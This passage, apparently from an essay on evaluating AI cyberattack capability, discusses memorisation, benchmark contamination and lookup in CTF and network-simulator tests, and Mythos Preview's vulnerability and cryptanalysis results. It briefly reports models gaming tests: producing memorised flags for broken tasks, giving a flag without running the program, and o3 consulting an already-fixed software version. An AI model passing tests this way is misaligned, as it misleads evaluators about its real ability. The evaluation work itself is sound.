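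The distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests is also hard to apply to language models. Simon and colleagues could say that a test network was denser than any in training because they had set the density. An evaluator can't tell whether a new company network falls within the range of a language model's training data, because nobody has measured that range. The model has probably read about hundreds of network designs in manuals, incident reports and CTF write-ups.

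CTF collections are more varied than the simulators. All the networks in NASimJax involve the same few kinds of decision, whereas a CTF benchmark may require cryptography, program analysis and attacks on websites. A high score on held-out networks is therefore well-defined evidence about a narrow skill, while a high score on a CTF benchmark covers more skills but it is less clear what it predicts.

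### When the generator is public

A small reinforcement learning agent learns only from what happens in the simulator, so it makes no difference whether its generator's code is public. A language model, however, can learn about the generator by reading. NASim's documentation, for example, describes how its generator places sensitive hosts. A model that had read it could know where to look on a network it had never seen, even one generated from a new seed.

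A language model won 95% of its episodes in NetSecGame without any training there. According to Lukáš and colleagues, the simulator is free software, so the model could have read about it beforehand. Their results don't show that it had, and the model's written instructions already contained the rules. But while success on new addresses could rule out such familiarity for an agent that started from random weights, it can't for a language model.

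The parts of a generated target can also be public. Jiang and colleagues took the parts for RangeBench from Vulhub and CVE-Factory, two existing collections of vulnerable software.

Keeping the test private helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer may store the questions that evaluators send to its model and use them to train later models. Running a private challenge through a developer's online service may therefore give the developer a copy. A private test also requires everyone else to trust the organisation that runs it.

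### Learning and looking things up during an attempt

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a test, so the test is zero-shot even if the model adapts within an attempt. But a language model can adapt much more than most simulated attackers can. It can read a program's source code, write a small test, study the error message and change its plan, sometimes over millions of tokens.

Liu and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 attack the same vulnerable service twice, failing with an existing attack toolkit in one attempt and taking over the machine with an exploit it wrote itself in the other. Agents in the same study also changed their methods when antivirus software removed their files. By contrast, the frozen DQN agents in NetSecGame could not learn a new response to an obstacle they had not met in training.

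This kind of adaptation is a general skill, and arguably the one that matters most on an unfamiliar target. But it makes the score depend on how long the agent is allowed to work, as the token-limit failures in Evolve-CTF illustrated. The score also reflects the combination of model, tools and budget, so a weak result may come from any of the three.

Language model agents can look things up, which attackers in the simulators cannot do, so their evaluators have to decide which information is fair to use. CAISI objects to information that goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what the agent would have in the real situation. In one of its examples, from a software repair test based on old bugs, OpenAI's o3 solved two of the 498 tasks after looking at a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. A programmer working on a new bug would have no such version to look at.

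Under this rule, an attacker may read a manual or a public description of a known flaw, since real attackers can do the same, but may not copy the flag from a write-up. The rule is less clear about a write-up of a very similar challenge, which might contain most of the solution but which a real attacker might well have.

### Knowledge and memorisation

In reinforcement learning, "memorisation" usually means learning something that works only on the training instances, such as a fixed route through one network. But much of what language models remember is useful elsewhere. Human security testers are likewise expected to remember which versions of common programs have serious flaws, and this is not considered cheating.

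Remembered items differ in how many targets they work on. A flag works on only one challenge. A walkthrough of a challenge may contain a technique that applies elsewhere, but the exact steps probably don't. An exploit for a published flaw may work on every machine that still runs the vulnerable version. Knowledge of a whole class of flaws, such as programs that fail to check the length of their input, can help with software that nobody has examined.

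The clearest cases of memorisation come from challenges that no amount of skill could solve. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Transluce, a research organisation, that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken CTF tasks by producing memorised answers. Similarly, a DeepSeek model gave the right InterCode-CTF flag without running the necessary program. When a challenge works properly, the record of an attempt may look the same whether the model remembered the method or worked it out.

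Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut example in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When they asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs published by other people. It may still have needed considerable skill to get an exploit working, but success in those cases is weaker evidence of what it could do with a flaw nobody had written about.

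Jiang and colleagues mention methods that turn CTF write-ups into synthetic practice records without running the challenges. If the write-ups cover other challenges, this is ordinary teaching, since people learn from write-ups too. But if they cover the benchmark's own challenges, it contaminates the test. Outsiders can't tell which is the case unless the developer lists the write-ups.

Network simulators mostly give every agent the same list of exploits, so no agent gains an advantage by having read about more flaws. A CTF benchmark combines an agent's knowledge and its ability to use that knowledge in one score. This is closer to real attacks, but evaluators can't tell from the score how much each contributed. RangeBench's information levels have the same problem.

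### Whether remembered exploits should count

One view is that a risk evaluation should count every working exploit, whatever its origin. The owner of a compromised machine suffers the same harm whether the attacker discovered the flaw or read about it. Carlini and colleagues also point out that most people who find and exploit flaws reuse familiar types of weakness. If a model can exploit published flaws quickly, organisations have less time to install updates.

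Results on known flaws matter even when they don't test discovery, because software that hasn't been updated still has those flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave models flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine that a newer version had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test environment left out some of the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on Firefox.

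The opposing view is that counting remembered exploits makes a model's score a misleading forecast. If half of a model's successes depend on published solutions, its score will overstate what it can do against software with no published flaws. Software updates also make remembered exploits less useful, but not the ability to find new flaws. Carlini and colleagues turned to previously unknown flaws largely because tests on known ones can't reliably distinguish new ability from recall.

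Both views can be right because they concern different questions. A remembered exploit should count in an estimate of present harm, at least if vulnerable machines are still in use, but not as evidence that a model can find flaws in new software. A remembered flag should count for neither, since it is no use to an attacker.

The definition of a general exploit policy allows some remembered knowledge, because an unfamiliar network may run familiar software. An agent that breaks into many such networks by recognising old flaws has a skill that carries over to new targets. That skill may be enough against a poorly maintained company network but may be of little use against one where every program is up to date.

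### Weaknesses nobody had published

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's discovery of a previously unknown flaw must be genuine, since the model can't recall a solution that nobody has found. Testing models on unknown flaws requires no held-out set or access to the training data. It also makes looking things up less of a problem, because there is no answer to find.

Carlini and colleagues ran their searches in isolated environments without an internet connection. They gave Mythos Preview a program with its source code and a short request to find a security flaw. The model's findings included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The flaws were previously unknown, but the researchers describe the model's exploitation techniques as well understood. Applying known techniques to new flaws resembles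 how human experts work, and it means general knowledge from training still played a large part.

A list of discoveries doesn't show how often the model fails. The researchers searched OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total, and the search produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

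Another of their tests does report how many targets the model tried. They ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a scale of one to five. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades and took full control of the program in ten cases:

595 / 7,000 ≈ 8.5%; 10 / 7,000 ≈ 0.14%.

Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes in the lowest two grades and never took full control. This result is better evidence of breadth than a few famous flaws. But a crash isn't necessarily a useful security flaw, and the percentages are low partly because heavily tested software has few flaws left, so they aren't comparable with CTF solve rates. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail are also of one type, errors in how a program handles memory, which they chose partly because automatic tools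 can confirm such errors reliably.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It found a clear jump in exploitation, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval three to 13 months). The gain in discovery was harder to judge because the best models had already saturated the available benchmarks. Most of the evidence for the jump in exploitation comes from known flaws, where recall could have helped. The evidence on discovery excludes recall of a published flaw, but it measures progress much less precisely.

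Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. This suggests that earlier tools had already found most of the flaws it could find.

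Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small open models recovered much of the same analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort works for AISLE, a startup that sells its own security system. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated* replies that AISLE had shown the models which code to examine and given them detailed hints. Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a large program. The small models' results therefore cast doubt on how rare the ability to recognise flaws is, but provide little evidence about the ability to find them.

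### Discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results in which the weakness lay in the mathematics, not in a program. The first concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a way to reduce the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38:

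2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million times less work.

The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK. The second result was an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far too slow to use.

In the HAWK project, the model had access to published research and began with a long review of it. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not shown that one could be found in HAWK. The model supplied that step. The result depended on both existing knowledge and new reasoning. Banning all reading in a test would have made this result less likely and would not have made it more genuine.

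People helped in both cases, although they contributed little of the mathematics. On HAWK, a non-specialist researcher advised on managing the project. On AES, the model at first treated the problem as impossible, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. Each result cost about $100,000. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

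The HAWK attack is stronger evidence than the AES attack because it runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can check whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is too slow to run, so the claim that it works depends on a mathematical argument. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blogger also considers the two results very different in quality.

Anthropic calls these attacks the strongest it has found so far, so they are a selection of the model's best work. It mentions smaller improvements on several other methods, but doesn't say how many attempts produced nothing. One success on HAWK shows that the model can sometimes do this kind of research, but not how likely it is to break another method or whether the same ability would help it move through a company network.

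CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academic researchers, is a broader measure, with 191 tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier cryptographic methods, and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength methods in a harder group. These figures at least show how success varies across many targets. But the benchmark is now available to others, so later models may train on its tasks or published solutions to them.

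### What still carries over

Some parts of the reinforcement learning method don't require a known training set. Researchers can still change one feature of a target, keep the rest the same and report the effect. This shows which changes make a model perform worse, though not how much the model has memorised.

Evolve-CTF arranges its 24 versions as a tree, with each version differing from its parent by one transformation. Honarvar and colleagues can therefore measure how renaming affects the solve rate in different settings, which a single average over all 24 versions would not show. Renaming lowered the solve rate by 0.9 points on programs with added comments, 4.1 points on those with added conditional statements and 4.9 points on those with added functions.

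RangeBench applies the same principle to networks by offering each attack chain in four sizes that differ only in the surrounding machines. Agents could often cope with the extra machines, but only with much more work. Jiang and colleagues found that success fell modestly on the largest networks, while the median number of tool uses rose by 51% to 74%, depending on the model.

It is also useful to report where each flaw came from. Recalling a published exploit could help with only about half of the web flaws in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, but each model's headline score combines all of them.

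Developers could restore part of the missing comparison. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes results on a public test either release the training data or report how much it overlaps with the test. They compare this to expecting statisticians to report confidence intervals. A developer that knows which challenges appeared in training can score those separately from the rest. The difference between the two scores would still not be a true generalisation gap, because the two groups might differ in difficulty and a search for matching text can miss a write-up of a challenge. But it would give outsiders a figure they cannot currently calculate.
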